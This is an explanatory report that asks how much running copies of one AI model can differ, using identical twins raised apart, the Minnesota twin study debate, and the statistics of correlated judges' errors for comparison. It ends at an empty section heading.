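# Identical twins and scientists trained alike as guides to how far copies of one AI can differ

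## The question and the things being compared

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a very large set of numbers and a procedure that uses them to continue text. An AI company trains the model once, at great expense, and can then run it on as many computers as it can pay for. Each running instance uses the same numbers. Companies and researchers already run instances in groups, with some writing code and others checking it, or with several attempting the same problem and voting on the answer. How much a group improves on a single instance depends on how much its members differ in the mistakes they make and the ideas they produce. Instances that are alike in both will not catch one another's mistakes and will mostly repeat one another's work.

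Nobody has settled how far instances of one model can differ, but people offer two useful comparisons. Identical twins start life with the same genes, and psychologists have spent about a century measuring how alike they turn out. Scientists who trained under the same supervisor often share methods and tastes, and researchers have studied what passes from teacher to student. Either comparison can help answer two questions that people often confuse: how alike two minds score on a trait, such as intelligence, and how often they make the same mistake. The second question matters more for a group of machines that is supposed to check its own work.

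### What a copy is

In this report, a *copy* is one running instance of an AI model, with the same weights as every other instance of that model. The *weights* are the numbers that training sets and that determine how the model responds to any input. After training, the developer normally leaves them unchanged, and nothing a user types alters them.

Two copies can still behave quite differently, mostly because they are given different text. This text, called the *context*, includes the instructions, any documents, and the conversation so far. A copy whose context includes a log of failed experiments will probably suggest different next steps from a copy without the log. The context can also include a *persona*, a character or role that the instructions tell a copy to adopt ("you are a sceptical statistician"). *Memory* also works through the context. A copy stores notes, and the software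 later puts them back into its context. After a month of work on different problems, two copies may therefore have very different notes to read before they answer, even though their weights are still identical.

The other source of difference is chance. A model writes in tokens, each a word or a piece of one. At every step it computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software uses those probabilities to draw one at random. The chosen token joins the context, so one early difference can lead two copies to write very different text. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one. At zero it always picks the most likely token, so two copies with the same context write the same text, apart from the effects of small rounding differences in the hardware.

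Drawing a second answer from the same weights and context is a bit like asking one person the same question again. Fiechter and Kornell (2021), in *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within*, showed people between 50 and 100 asterisks and asked how many they had seen. Averaging one person's several guesses was more accurate than a single guess, and averaging across different people was more accurate still. In a second experiment, participants first did 12 practice trials with feedback. Their accuracy rose sharply and their guesses no longer varied much. Averaging a person's own guesses then stopped helping, though averaging across people still did. Experiments would be needed to show whether a language model behaves like this, but averaging its answers would likewise not help if they hardly varied.

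*Fine-tuning* is further training that changes a model's weights. It produces a new model that is closely related to the old one but no longer a copy of it. The distinction matters because several of the more hopeful claims about diverse teams of AI are about fine-tuned relatives rather than copies.

### Twins and training lineages

Identical twins come from one fertilised egg that splits early in development, so they have almost exactly the same DNA. Fraternal twins come from two eggs and, like other siblings, share on average about half of the genes that differ from person to person. Both kinds usually grow up in one home, so if identical twins are more alike on a trait than fraternal twins, genes are probably part of the reason. *Twins raised apart* are identical twins who were separated early in life and grew up in different homes. They are rarer, but more useful for the present question.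 A *training lineage* is a chain of scientists in which each supervisor trains students who go on to train their own. Its members have different genes but similar training. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, list similar education and training, along with access to the same information, among the reasons why experts' judgments are correlated. Copies of an AI model share a starting point, as identical twins do, and training, as scientists in a lineage do, because they begin with the same weights, which already contain what the model learned in training.

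### Copies counted as researchers

The answer matters most for forecasts of very fast AI progress, many of which depend on the number of automated researchers. In these forecasts, once an AI model can do the work of a good AI researcher, its owner can run a great many copies, and these copies will build a better model, which will make still better researchers. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that soon after this point a company could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of Forethought contrasts thousands or millions of copies with perhaps "double digits" of people behind the biggest innovations today.

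Other estimates are as large. *Counting AGIs* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, saying that the computers used to train a model could run "millions of instances" of it. A blog post, *How large of an army could you make*, estimates about a million copies in 2050, each working at 100 times human speed, which would produce about 270,000 years of work every day. Assuming 200,000 human AI researchers, the post puts their combined output at 547 years of work a day. It says its own estimates are uncertain by several orders of magnitude.

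The same habit appears in formal economics. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) combines human researchers, automated researchers and the computing power for experiments into one quantity, research effort, so that historical data on human researchers can help predict what AI researchers will achieve. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats gains in efficiency as population growth among AI researchers, because more of them can run when each costs less. These simplifications are reasonable, but each new human researcher in the historical data brought a somewhat different education and set of hunches. If each new copy of an AI adds much less variety, a model calibrated on human history will overstate what the copy contributes.

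Phil Trammell, the head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, makes the general version of this objection in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He argues that a factory with twice the inputs can at least make the same goods twice, whereas research with twice the inputs may make the same discovery twice, and a second blueprint for the same algorithm is worth almost nothing. Extra researchers therefore help only to the extent that someone can split the research into different useful tasks, have people do them at the same time, and combine the results.

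Standard growth models allow for diminishing returns to extra researchers, but they assume that each doubling of the research force speeds progress by the same proportion, so that enough researchers could make technology advance at any speed. Trammell finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers, with today's tools, could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test the improvements, probably over several rounds. In Trammell's model, the useful amount of research is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the "parallelization technology" for dividing and coordinating their work. If that technology improves as fast as the number of researchers grows, the usual forecast of an explosion still holds. If it lags, the explosion is slower, and if it lags badly enough, growth may be faster without any runaway acceleration.

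Some of the limits in this argument would apply to any researchers. Training runs take time, and some experiments have to wait for the results of others. The likeness of copies is an additional problem. Trammell writes that AI instances today are much less diverse than a human team of the same size, and calls this "a severe limitation". Even if every instance of one model, Claude Fable 5, were as smart as Einstein in every sense, they would share their biases, and a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. Bohr, the Danish physicist, argued with Einstein for decades over what quantum mechanics meant, and a second Einstein would presumably have had the same objections to it as the first. Trammell offers this only as an illustration and gives no measurement of how alike the instances are.

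Trammell also expects the situation to reverse, because artificial neural networks are far easier to reshape than brains. Investment in fine-tuning and in continual learning (training that keeps changing a model's weights while it works) should "eventually" make AI teams more diverse than human ones. This may well be right, but it concerns models whose weights differ, so it leaves open how diverse a team of exact copies can be. Trammell also points out that new instances can start with identical weights and contexts and can share code and experiment logs without years of education, which ought to make them much easier to coordinate than people. A company that made its instances very different from one another might lose some of that advantage.

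### An older disagreement

A short exchange in the comments under *How large of an army could you make* presents both sides of the question. One reader objected that each human learns from a tiny, unique part of the world's information, while instances of one AI system learn from nearly the same data. The reader supposed that these instances would think very much alike, and that a million of them would be no more creative than a single AI with more bandwidth.

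The reply granted the point and gave three reasons not to worry much about it. The first was that a million copies of the person replying could still get a great deal done. This is surely true, but it concerns the quantity of work. It applies best where the work divides into separate pieces, so that one copy can learn accounting while another learns chemical engineering, and it is little help in judging whether either would notice the other's errors. The second reason was that a model trained on the writing of billions of people might have all of their ways of thinking latent in it. If so, a persona might be enough to bring out a different one in each copy. The third was that copies could diverge. If each had a memory that it could read and write, and they worked on different problems, they would in time develop different perspectives.

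The second and third reasons are testable, but they leave uncertain how deep the differences go. Two copies with separate memories will know different things, which is useful, but each copy interprets its memories with the same weights. If those weights lead a copy to trust a certain kind of bad argument, different memories may or may not correct it.

The economist Robin Hanson describes a society of copies in much more detail in *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016). The copies are "ems", short for brain emulations. Someone makes an em by scanning a human brain and running a model of it on a computer. A new copy has exactly the same memories and mental habits as the em it was copied from, and the two have separate experiences from then on. All the copies of one original person make up a clan. Hanson expects ems to trust their clans more than people now trust their families or even an identical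 twin. In a passage that the economist Bryan Caplan quotes in *Hanson's Predictions*, Hanson calls an em's fellow clan members "super-twins". An em has perhaps billions of them and can talk to them or ask them for help at any time.

Hanson's clans would not be good at catching errors. To stay united, they may discourage open disagreement and have members dwell more on their shared mental style and early memories than on recent opinions, which often differ. But Hanson expects work teams to contain a variety of information sources and thinking styles, which suggests that employers would recruit from several clans. He also predicts faster innovation, mostly through many small improvements. Caplan doubts this and asks why innovation would not slow down instead if the innovators all descend from a few people. In Hanson's scenario, most wages go to the thousand most productive clans. A company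 that runs a single language model has only one clan, though it learned from the writing of a great many people.

### What a crowd of similar judges is worth

Some arithmetic makes the argument about shared mistakes more exact. Suppose that *n* judges each estimate the same quantity. Over many questions, each judge's errors average zero and have the same variance, s², which is then the average squared error. Any two judges' errors have a correlation of *r*. At r = 0, one judge's error doesn't help predict the other's, and at r = 1, the two always make the same error.

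Now average the *n* estimates. The variance of a sum is the total of every judge's own variance and of every pair's covariance. There are *n* variances of s² each, and n(n − 1) covariances of rs² each, counting both orders of every pair. Dividing a sum by *n* divides its variance by n², so

variance of the average = [ns² + n(n − 1)rs²] / n² = s²[r + (1 − r)/n].

The second form splits the error into two parts. The judges all share one part, rs², which stays the same however many judges there are. The other part, (1 − r)s², is specific to each judge, and averaging divides it by *n*.

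With *m* fully independent judges the variance of the average would be s²/m. Setting this equal to the expression above and solving for *m* gives the *effective number*, which is how many fully independent judges would be as accurate on average as the actual group:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

The effective number of judges is at most 1/r, because r + (1 − r)/n is never less than r. With a thousand judges, it is about 9.9 if r is 0.1, 2.0 if r is 0.5, and 1.1 if r is 0.9.

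| Number of judges | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 1.98 | 1.11 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 1.11 |
| Ceiling (1/r) | 10 | 2 | 1.11 |

At a correlation of 0.9, the 999 judges after the first together add about as much information as a ninth of one independent judge. Even at 0.1, the last 900 judges together add less than one independent judge would.

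The formula is much older than language models. Broomell and Budescu credit it to a 1985 analysis of human experts by Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, takes it from a 1965 textbook on survey sampling by Leslie Kish. Kohli had nine models from seven families judge whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine worth about 2.2 independent judges and means that no number of similar models would be worth more than about 2.6. By a rougher estimate over three such sets of questions, ten human labels per question were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges. Raising the temperature of all nine models from 0 to 0.5 changed their effective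 number only from 2.18 to 2.17, so a moderate amount of randomness did not remove their shared errors.

Those were different models, with different weights. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, used two judges that were closer to copies. Both were fine-tuned by the same method from one model and differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the chance element in training. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, against an average of 0.24 between different models in the same comparison, and adding the second judge raised the group's effective number by only 0.11. This suggests that changing the weights does not automatically produce diversity. It doesn't refute Trammell's hopes for fine-tuning, because nobody was trying to make the two judges differ. Three leading models from three separate companies made even more similar errors, with a correlation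 of 0.56 on one test.

An effective number of judges measures how far their errors scatter. It does not account for a bias they all share, so if every judge guesses ten per cent too high, the average will also be ten per cent too high. It does not measure accuracy either, and good judges who err together can still beat a varied group with weaker members. In experiments by Hossain and colleagues, the three leading models were worth only 1.4 independent judges, yet their majority vote was right 93.3 per cent of the time, compared with 91.5 per cent for a mixed group of eleven models worth 3.8 independent judges.

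The formula also concerns averaging and, more loosely, voting, but in a search for new ideas one success may be enough. Suppose that each copy has a 90 per cent chance of choosing the same obvious plan and a 10 per cent chance of choosing a better one. A vote among ten copies will almost always favour the obvious plan, but if their random draws are independent, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one copy tries the better one. A little randomness therefore helps a lot when an easy test can recognise the better plan, but without such a test the group has to rely on voting.

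Finally, a correlation from twin research cannot go into this formula. A *twin correlation* is the share of the variation in a trait that lies between twin pairs and not within them. A value of 1 means that twins always match, and 0 means that they are no more alike than strangers. Researchers compute it across many pairs, usually from one total score per person, whereas the *r* in the formula comes from the errors of particular judges across many questions. If two twins each get 80 out of 100 questions right, their scores match perfectly, but their errors may not. If they missed the same 20 questions, their errors have a correlation of 1. If they missed entirely different ones, the correlation is −0.25, and each could correct all of the other's mistakes.

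Correlations between experts' estimates can cause a similar confusion. Broomell and Budescu describe a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its yearly advertising pages from the same five pieces of information. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. Some of that agreement comes from shared errors and some from shared knowledge, which would make two forecasters agree completely if neither made any errors.

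Two test-takers can both get a multiple-choice question wrong and still choose different answers. *Error agreement* is how often they choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Measuring it in twins requires giving both twins the same questions and comparing their answers to each one.

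## How alike identical twins are when raised apart

Identical twins raised together share their genes, their parents and usually their school, so it is hard to tell which of these makes them alike. Twins raised apart share much less besides their genes. They are also the closest human equivalent to two copies of a model that have worked for years from different contexts.

### The logic of the design

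Suppose that a test score is the sum of a genetic part and a part due to everything else, including upbringing, luck and errors in the test. Suppose also that the two parts vary independently, with variances G and E. Identical twins have the same genetic part. If they have nothing else in common, the covariance of their scores is G, and dividing it by the total variance gives

correlation of identical twins raised apart = G / (G + E).

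The fraction on the right is the trait's *heritability*, the share of its variation in a population that goes with genetic differences. A heritability of 0.7 for intelligence means that genetic differences account for 70 per cent of the variance in scores among the people studied, not that genes supply 70 per cent of anyone's intelligence.

If the twins' separate surroundings are alike in ways that affect the score, the covariance includes an extra amount and the correlation overstates heritability. Fraternal twins raised apart offer a check. They share about half of the genes that vary, so their correlation should consist of half the heritability plus the same extra amount. Subtracting it from the identical twins' correlation removes the extra amount, so

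heritability = 2 × (identical correlation − fraternal correlation).

Geneticists call this Falconer's formula. It assumes that the surroundings of separated fraternal twins are as alike as those of separated identical twins, and that the effects of different genes add together. It also needs many more twin pairs than the simpler method, because it doubles the difference between two uncertain estimates.

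### The Minnesota study

Thomas Bouchard, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, began the best-known study of twins raised apart in 1979, after hearing of two brothers from Ohio who were both called James. The mathematician David Bessis retells their story in *Twins reared apart do not exist*. Different families had adopted them soon after birth. Each had married a Linda and then a Betty, and as a boy each had owned a dog called Toy and had an adopted brother called Larry. The coincidences made the brothers famous. Genes can't determine an adopted brother's name, though, and Bessis suspects that the shared name Larry instead reflects how alike the two families were.

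Most of the other twins volunteered after seeing media coverage of the study or appeals for participants. By 2000 the team had 81 identical and 56 fraternal pairs. The psychologist Jay Joseph's critical history, *A Reevaluation of the 1990 "Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart" IQ Study* (2022), reports that about 45 per cent of the twins came from the United States and 32 per cent from England. Each pair went through a week of psychological and medical tests.

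The main results appeared in the journal *Science* in *Sources of human psychological differences* (Bouchard, Lykken, McGue and colleagues, 1990), which linked about 70 per cent of the variation in IQ to genes. By then the study had 56 identical pairs, with an average age of 41. On average, the twins had spent five months together before they were separated and first met again 30 years later. Their total time in contact averaged about two years, but ranged from one week to more than 23 years.

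| Trait | Identical twins raised apart | Identical twins raised together |
|---|---|---|
| IQ (Wechsler test) | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| IQ (Raven and Mill Hill tests) | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| General ability, from a battery of tests | 0.78 | not available |
| Specific mental abilities (two batteries) | 0.45 and 0.48 | not available |
| Personality (two questionnaires) | 0.50 and 0.48 | 0.49 and 0.49 |
| Occupational interests | 0.39 | 0.48 |
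| Religiosity | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Traditional attitudes | 0.53 | 0.50 |

The IQ correlations come from only 42 to 48 pairs, so differences of a few hundredths mean nothing. People were more surprised by the lower half of the table, which shows that twins raised apart were about as similar in personality, interests and attitudes as twins raised together. Even the twins raised together were only moderately alike in personality, so this result does not mean that separated twins have nearly the same personality. With a correlation of 0.5, half of the variation lies within pairs. Sharing a home seems to add little to twins' likeness in personality, and twins who share both genes and a home can still differ a great deal.

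Twins raised together are much easier to find, and studies of them cover far more traits. In 2015 Polderman and colleagues combined nearly all the twin studies published between 1958 and 2012. *Majority of human traits do not show evidence for sex-specific genetic and environmental effects*, a later analysis of the same database, counts 17,804 traits from 2,748 studies. *Missing compared to what* reports an average heritability of 0.49 across all traits, with another 0.17 of the variation attributed to the home and other surroundings that twins share. Identical twins who grow up together share both their genes and these surroundings, so the figures imply an average correlation of roughly 0.65, and about the same for cognitive traits. The remaining third or so of the variation is attributed to the *non-shared environment*, which covers everything that makes twins from one home differ, including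 chance and measurement error. If separated twins share only their genes, their correlation on an average trait should be nearer 0.5.

### From correlations to gaps

A correlation of 0.75 sounds close to identity, but it leaves larger differences than most people expect. Let two people's scores have the same standard deviation, *s*, and a correlation of *r*. The variance of the difference between them is s² + s² − 2rs², or 2s²(1 − r). If scores follow a normal curve, the average size of a difference, ignoring its sign, is its standard deviation times √(2/π). This gives

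average gap = 2s × √((1 − r)/π).

IQ tests have a standard deviation of 15. Two strangers' scores are uncorrelated (r = 0) and differ by 16.9 points on average. Twins whose scores correlate at r = 0.75 differ by half as much, 8.5 points, because the average gap is proportional to the square root of 1 − r. About one such twin pair in six differs by 15 points or more, compared with almost half of all pairs of strangers. Even one person who takes a test twice will usually get two different scores, which differ by 5.4 points on average if their correlation is 0.9.

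The table below applies the formula to correlations that Lee (2010) pooled in *Review of intelligence and how to get it* from studies of older adolescents and adults published since 1978.

| Pair | IQ correlation | Average gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| Identical twins raised together | 0.84 | 6.8 |
| Identical twins raised apart | 0.77 | 8.1 |
| Ordinary siblings raised together | 0.42 | 12.9 |
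| Fraternal twins raised together | 0.37 | 13.4 |
| Fraternal twins raised apart | 0.36 | 13.5 |
| Adoptive siblings | 0.05 | 16.5 |
| Strangers | 0 | 16.9 |

Some pairs' IQ scores differ by much more than the average. In a 1937 study, one separated twin, Gladys, had an IQ of 92 and her sister Helen had 116. One Minnesota pair differed by 29 points. *Genome-Wide DNA Methylation and Gene Expression Analyses of Monozygotic Twins* describes 17 identical pairs, selected from 240 for their unequal scores, who differed by 15 to 45 points. All of these figures compare total scores, so they don't measure how many mistakes the twins shared.

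### The missing fraternal twins

Joseph thinks that the Minnesota study found no good evidence that genes affect IQ. His most serious charge concerns the fraternal twins, whom Bouchard had planned from the start to use as a control group. Bouchard wrote in 1986 that they would help to test whether biased placement or recruitment explained the likeness of the identical twins. By 1990 the team had 30 fraternal pairs, but the *Science* paper gave no results for them, citing a lack of space and the small sample. Joseph replies that the team published results from 25 to 31 fraternal pairs in other papers at about that time. The estimate of 70 per cent came from the identical twins alone, on the assumption that they shared nothing but genes.

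Nancy Segal, a member of the team, finally published the Wechsler test correlations in a 2012 book. They were 0.62 for 74 identical pairs and 0.50 for 52 fraternal pairs. On the Raven test they were 0.55 and 0.42. Joseph calculates that differences this large would arise by chance about 17 or 18 per cent of the time if the true correlations were equal, so neither is statistically significant. He also accuses the team of p-hacking, which means trying several analyses and reporting the ones that give the desired result.

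Bouchard answered in *The Garden of Forking Paths* (Bouchard, 2023). He agreed that the fraternal sample was small, and said that the 1990 paper was a short report meant to repeat earlier studies of identical twins, with more analyses to follow. The rules that Joseph accused the team of breaking, such as registering an analysis plan in advance, did not exist at the time. Bouchard also pointed to a 1992 Swedish study of both kinds of twins, raised together and apart. It estimated the heritability of general ability at 0.81, with no effect of a shared home. He did not discuss the figures of 0.62 and 0.50.

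This is a gap in the defence. Falconer's formula turns the correlations of 0.62 for identical twins and 0.50 for fraternal twins into a heritability of only 0.24. With so few pairs the estimate is very uncertain, and a rough 95 per cent interval runs from zero to about 0.7. The Minnesota comparison is therefore compatible with a large genetic influence and with none. Joseph is wrong to treat the lack of a significant difference as evidence that there is no difference. If genes alone explained the identical twins' correlation, the fraternal twins' correlation should have been about 0.31, but a sample of 52 pairs could give 0.50 by chance.

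The results are clearer when the studies are pooled. In Lee's figures, the IQ correlation is 0.77 for identical twins raised apart (95 per cent interval 0.66 to 0.84) and 0.36 for fraternal twins raised apart (0.18 to 0.51). Segal's later figures would probably narrow that difference, but twins raised together show a similar one, with correlations of 0.84 for identical twins and 0.37 for fraternal twins. This is good evidence that genes matter for IQ, though the most famous study of the question adds less to it than its reputation suggests.

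Lee also cites a fuller statistical analysis of the Minnesota twins, published in 2007, which put the heritability of general ability at 0.77. Joseph objects to how it treated four tests on which the fraternal twins were more alike than the identical twins. The software gave more weight to the identical twins because there were more of them. Bouchard replies that the software was a standard public program. This removes any suspicion that the team rigged it, but the results for those four tests still depend mainly on the identical twins.

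Segal's book also reports that, at the end of the study, IQs differed by an average of 7.1 points between identical twins and 8.8 between fraternal twins. In *The 2023 Cremieux Reared-Apart Twin IQ Figure*, Joseph argues against comparing the first figure with the 17 points between two random people, because separated twins are the same age and usually grow up in similar social conditions. The numbers give his argument some support. With correlations of 0.62 and 0.50 and the usual standard deviation of 15, the expected gaps are 10.4 and 12.0 points. The reported gaps fit a standard deviation of only 10 or 11, and strangers drawn from such a group would differ by about 12 points. However, Lee gives the Minnesota twins a standard deviation of 14.8 after correcting for the rise in IQ scores over the generations, which is hard to reconcile with a figure of 10 or 11.

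### Whether the twins were really apart

Joseph's other main criticism is that most "separated" twins were only partly separated. Three earlier studies together published detailed life histories of 75 identical pairs. A third of the pairs were at least a year old when they were separated. Three quarters had some contact while growing up, and in 56 per cent of pairs a relative took in one or both twins. In 23 per cent, the twins later lived together for at least a year or grew up next door to each other. These figures do not cover the Minnesota twins, whose life histories the team has kept private. Joseph argues that, until outsiders can check those histories, they should assume that the Minnesota twins were no more separate than the others.

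Bouchard replies that he studied twins raised apart and never claimed that they had had no contact. Because the amount of contact varied, researchers could test whether it mattered. Susan Farber, a critic of the early studies, had identified a group of highly separated pairs without reporting their IQ correlation. Bouchard calculated it for 39 such pairs and got 0.76, against 0.75 for all 82 pairs. Another critic, Howard Taylor, had found a higher correlation among twins who grew up with relatives (0.75) than among those who did not (0.56). When Bouchard repeated the comparison with a second IQ test that some of the same twins had taken, the correlation was lower among those who grew up with relatives (0.66) than among those who did not (0.77). The Swedish study found no effect of age at separation or number of years apart. Contact therefore probably explains little of the twins' similarity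 in IQ.

Bouchard attributes the secrecy to a guarantee of confidentiality and says that some participants would be easy to identify even now. One pair in the 1937 study sued its authors for revealing their IQ scores. This is a good reason to withhold life histories, but the team could still have published a correlation for 30 fraternal pairs. Joseph adds that Bouchard and Segal let trusted colleagues see the raw data.

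Even twins who never meet may have similar surroundings. Joseph lists 15 things that they might share, including the womb, their looks, their social class, their culture and the experience of adoption. Any of these can raise the twins' IQ correlation only if it differs from one pair to another, is alike within pairs, and affects IQ. By Lee's formula, a feature of the home adds *a*² × *b* to the correlation, where *a* is the feature's effect on IQ in standard deviations and *b* is the correlation between the two twins' homes on that feature. A feature with an effect of 0.3 and a correlation of 0.5 between homes would add only 0.045.

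The Minnesota team measured many such features, including the parents' education and jobs, household possessions and family conflict. They estimated that none added more than 0.02. This is a fairly strong answer for the features they measured, though a father's job title may be a poor guide to what happens in a home.

The effect of the womb is harder to assess. Bouchard, citing a review from 1950, argues that conditions before birth mostly make identical twins differ, and Lee notes that their birth weights differ more than those of fraternal twins. Bessis stresses influences that both twins share, such as alcohol, smoking and lead, which may have been more common in pregnancies that ended in adoption. Both kinds of effect surely exist, but the Minnesota study did not measure their relative size.

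The last disagreement is partly about what to call genetic influence. Bouchard and his colleagues suggested in 1990 that genes act on the mind largely by leading people towards certain experiences. A child who likes books reads more and so learns more words, and an identical twin in another town may do the same. The team counted this as genetic influence. Joseph calls the reasoning circular because it assumes that genes cause the similar experiences in order to show that genes cause the similar scores. Bouchard says that the idea was only a plausible guess about how genes work and that the heritability estimate did not depend on it. Lee thinks the label matters little if nobody can easily separate a child's schooling from the child's inclinations. Either way, a high correlation between separated twins does not show that experience is unimportant, because the twins may have ended up with similar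 experiences.

### Twins with different schooling

In 2025 Jared Horvath and Katie Fabricant looked directly at one kind of experience, schooling. As Petrova (2025) describes in *Major IQ differences in identical twins linked to schooling*, they searched a century of publications for separated identical twins with both individual IQ scores and some account of their education, and found 87 pairs. They rated how much each pair's schooling differed in curriculum, teaching and length. One sign of different teaching was that the twins went to school in different countries. They then sorted the pairs into three groups.

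| Schooling | Pairs | Average IQ gap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 52 | 5.8 | 0.87 |
| Somewhat dissimilar | 25 | 12.1 | 0.80 |
| Very dissimilar | 10 | 15.1 | 0.56 |
| All pairs | 87 | 8.6 | 0.80 |

The twins with similar schooling were about as alike as twins who grow up in one home. The ten pairs with very different schooling differed by an average of 15.1 points, not far below the 17 expected of strangers, and news reports emphasized this. ScienceAlert's *Identical twins can have significant IQ differences shock study reveals* compared separated twins to total strangers. But strangers have a correlation of zero, and these ten pairs had 0.56. An average gap of 15.1 points fits that correlation only if the group's standard deviation was about 20, and strangers from a group with that much variation would differ by about 23 points. The same check on the middle group gives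 a standard deviation of about 24. The pairs with dissimilar schooling seem to have had unusually scattered scores, which widens the gaps regardless of any effect of schooling.

Ten pairs is also a very small sample. A rough 95 per cent interval for their correlation runs from about zero to almost 0.9, and a single pair 45 points apart would account for 4.5 points of the average gap. The trend over all 87 pairs is harder to dismiss as chance. The 35 pairs with at least some difference in schooling differed by about 13 points on average, more than twice as much as the 52 pairs with similar schooling.

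The cause of the trend is less certain. Schooling probably does raise IQ scores, and other research supports that. But no one assigned these children to schools at random, and a serious childhood illness, for example, might lead a twin both to leave school early and to score lower. Lee and Bouchard had warned long before about sorting the old cases into small groups, because differences found that way had disappeared on a second IQ test. It would be worth checking whether this trend also disappears on a second test. Other twin researchers do not seem to have replied so far.

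### The range of environments

If Horvath and Fabricant are even partly right, the correlation for separated twins depends on how many of them happened to go to very different schools. More generally, the twin correlation is G / (G + E), where G is the variance due to genes and E is the variance due to everything else, so it depends on how much the twins' surroundings vary. IQ has a standard deviation of 15, which makes its total variance 225. If 169 of this is genetic and 56 comes from everything else, the twin correlation is 0.75 and the average gap is 8.5 points. If the same people grew up in surroundings that produced three times as much variance, E would also be about 169. The correlation would fall to 0.50 and the average gap would grow to 14.7 points, although the genes would have exactly the same effect as before. Likewise, a measurement of how alike copies of a model are will depend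 on how varied their contexts were.

Differences among twins cannot come from anything that is the same in every home. If all the twins in a study had ten years of school, schooling cannot explain any of the differences in their scores, even if they would have scored far lower without it.

Separated twins have mostly grown up in a fairly narrow range of homes. Bessis compares them to two seeds from one apple, planted in separate pots on the same balcony. In most of the pairs James Shields studied in Britain in the 1950s, different branches of one family had brought up the twins. Adoption agencies also turn away the worst homes. Shields, whom Bessis quotes, wrote that the social differences between most of his twins' families were not very large, and that it would be unwise to expect genetic effects to show up as clearly if the differences were large.

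Lee accepts that a narrow range of homes could be a problem but thinks critics exaggerate it. The Minnesota twins described their family life in more varied ways than the people on whom the questionnaire was standardised. A study of adoptive families in the same state found that correcting for their narrower range raised the correlation between adoptive siblings' IQs by only 0.01. Another study followed Korean-born children whom an agency had placed in American families more or less at random. The families varied at least as much as the population in income and mothers' education, yet the correlation between adoptive siblings in years of schooling was only 0.16. These results make it unlikely that ordinary differences between American homes have large lasting effects on IQ.

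The Minnesota adoption researchers claimed only that their estimates held for the "broad middle class", and Lee agrees that severe abuse and neglect lower IQ. In a French study of half-siblings, children adopted by upper-middle-class families scored 12 to 15 points higher than those who stayed with their working-class mothers. Lee expects much of that advantage to have faded later, because the adopted children were only 6 to 13 years old. The home's effect on IQ does tend to shrink as children grow up, and PsyPost's *Groundbreaking study reveals the impact of genetics on IQ scores over time* reports that young separated twins became more alike with age.

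Heritability also varies between populations. *Individual differences in the learning potential of human beings* puts the heritability of IQ at between 50 and 80 per cent, and generally higher where more people have access to schooling, health care and enough food. This makes sense because more equal surroundings reduce E. But *Genetic and environmental variation in educational attainment*, which pooled 28 groups of twins from 16 countries, did not find this pattern for years of education. Heritability was 0.44 for people born before 1950 and 0.38 for those born later, when access to school was presumably wider.

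Separated twins also grow up at the same time, so twin studies cannot detect the effects of growing up in different periods, however large. One example is the Flynn effect, a rise in IQ scores of about three points per decade through much of the twentieth century, which was too fast to be genetic. At that rate, two people with the same genes who grew up fifty years apart would differ by about 15 points on the same test, nearly twice the usual gap between separated twins.

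## How identical twins and cloned animals come to differ

About half of the variation in personality lies within pairs of identical twins, even when they grow up together. Psychologists have spent decades looking for the cause, mostly without success. Biologists have instead studied the problem by raising genetically identical animals in surroundings as uniform as possible.

### One home, different people

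In *Nonshared environment*, Plomin (2024) traces the puzzle to a 1976 book by John Loehlin and Robert Nichols on 850 sets of twins. They attributed at least half of the variation in personality to the environment, but the environmental influences that mattered seemed almost unrelated between twins in the same pair. In 1987 the psychologists Robert Plomin and Denise Daniels gathered the evidence in an article on why children in the same family are so different. The journal printed it with 32 commentaries, whose writers disagreed about the causes but did not dispute the finding that growing up in the same home does little to make people's personalities alike. This finding fits well with the Minnesota twins, who were about equally alike in personality whether they grew up together or apart.

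The finding is about how alike children raised together become, so it does not show that homes have no effect. If a divorce makes one child anxious and the other self-reliant, it has changed both a great deal, but researchers will count its effect as part of the non-shared environment.

To show that an experience makes siblings differ, a researcher has to show that they experienced it differently, that this difference is correlated with how they turned out, and that genes do not explain the correlation. The last step is easy with identical twins. In 2000 Eric Turkheimer and Mary Waldron reviewed the studies that had tried this, which mostly measured things like how differently parents treated their children. The measured differences explained about 1 or 2 per cent of the variation in outcomes. Bigger studies have not explained more. Plomin describes one that followed 4,000 pairs of twins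 from preschool to adulthood. Parents' reports on many aspects of the children's surroundings predicted 0.2 per cent of the non-shared variation in the behaviour problems that the twins reported at 21.

Dramatic events do not explain the remaining differences either. Kenneth Kendler and Lisa Halberstadt interviewed pairs of identical twins in which only one twin had suffered from major depression. Only one pair traced the difference to a single event, a motorcycle accident, though the researchers had expected to hear about turning points.

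Experience may still matter a great deal despite these failures. Thousands of events might each have a tiny effect, or the effect of an event might depend on what else had happened to the person. A study that looks for the average effect of one kind of event would miss both. Plomin and Daniels called this possibility "the gloomy prospect", because the causes would be real but nobody could use them to predict how a child would turn out.

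### Error, chance and choice

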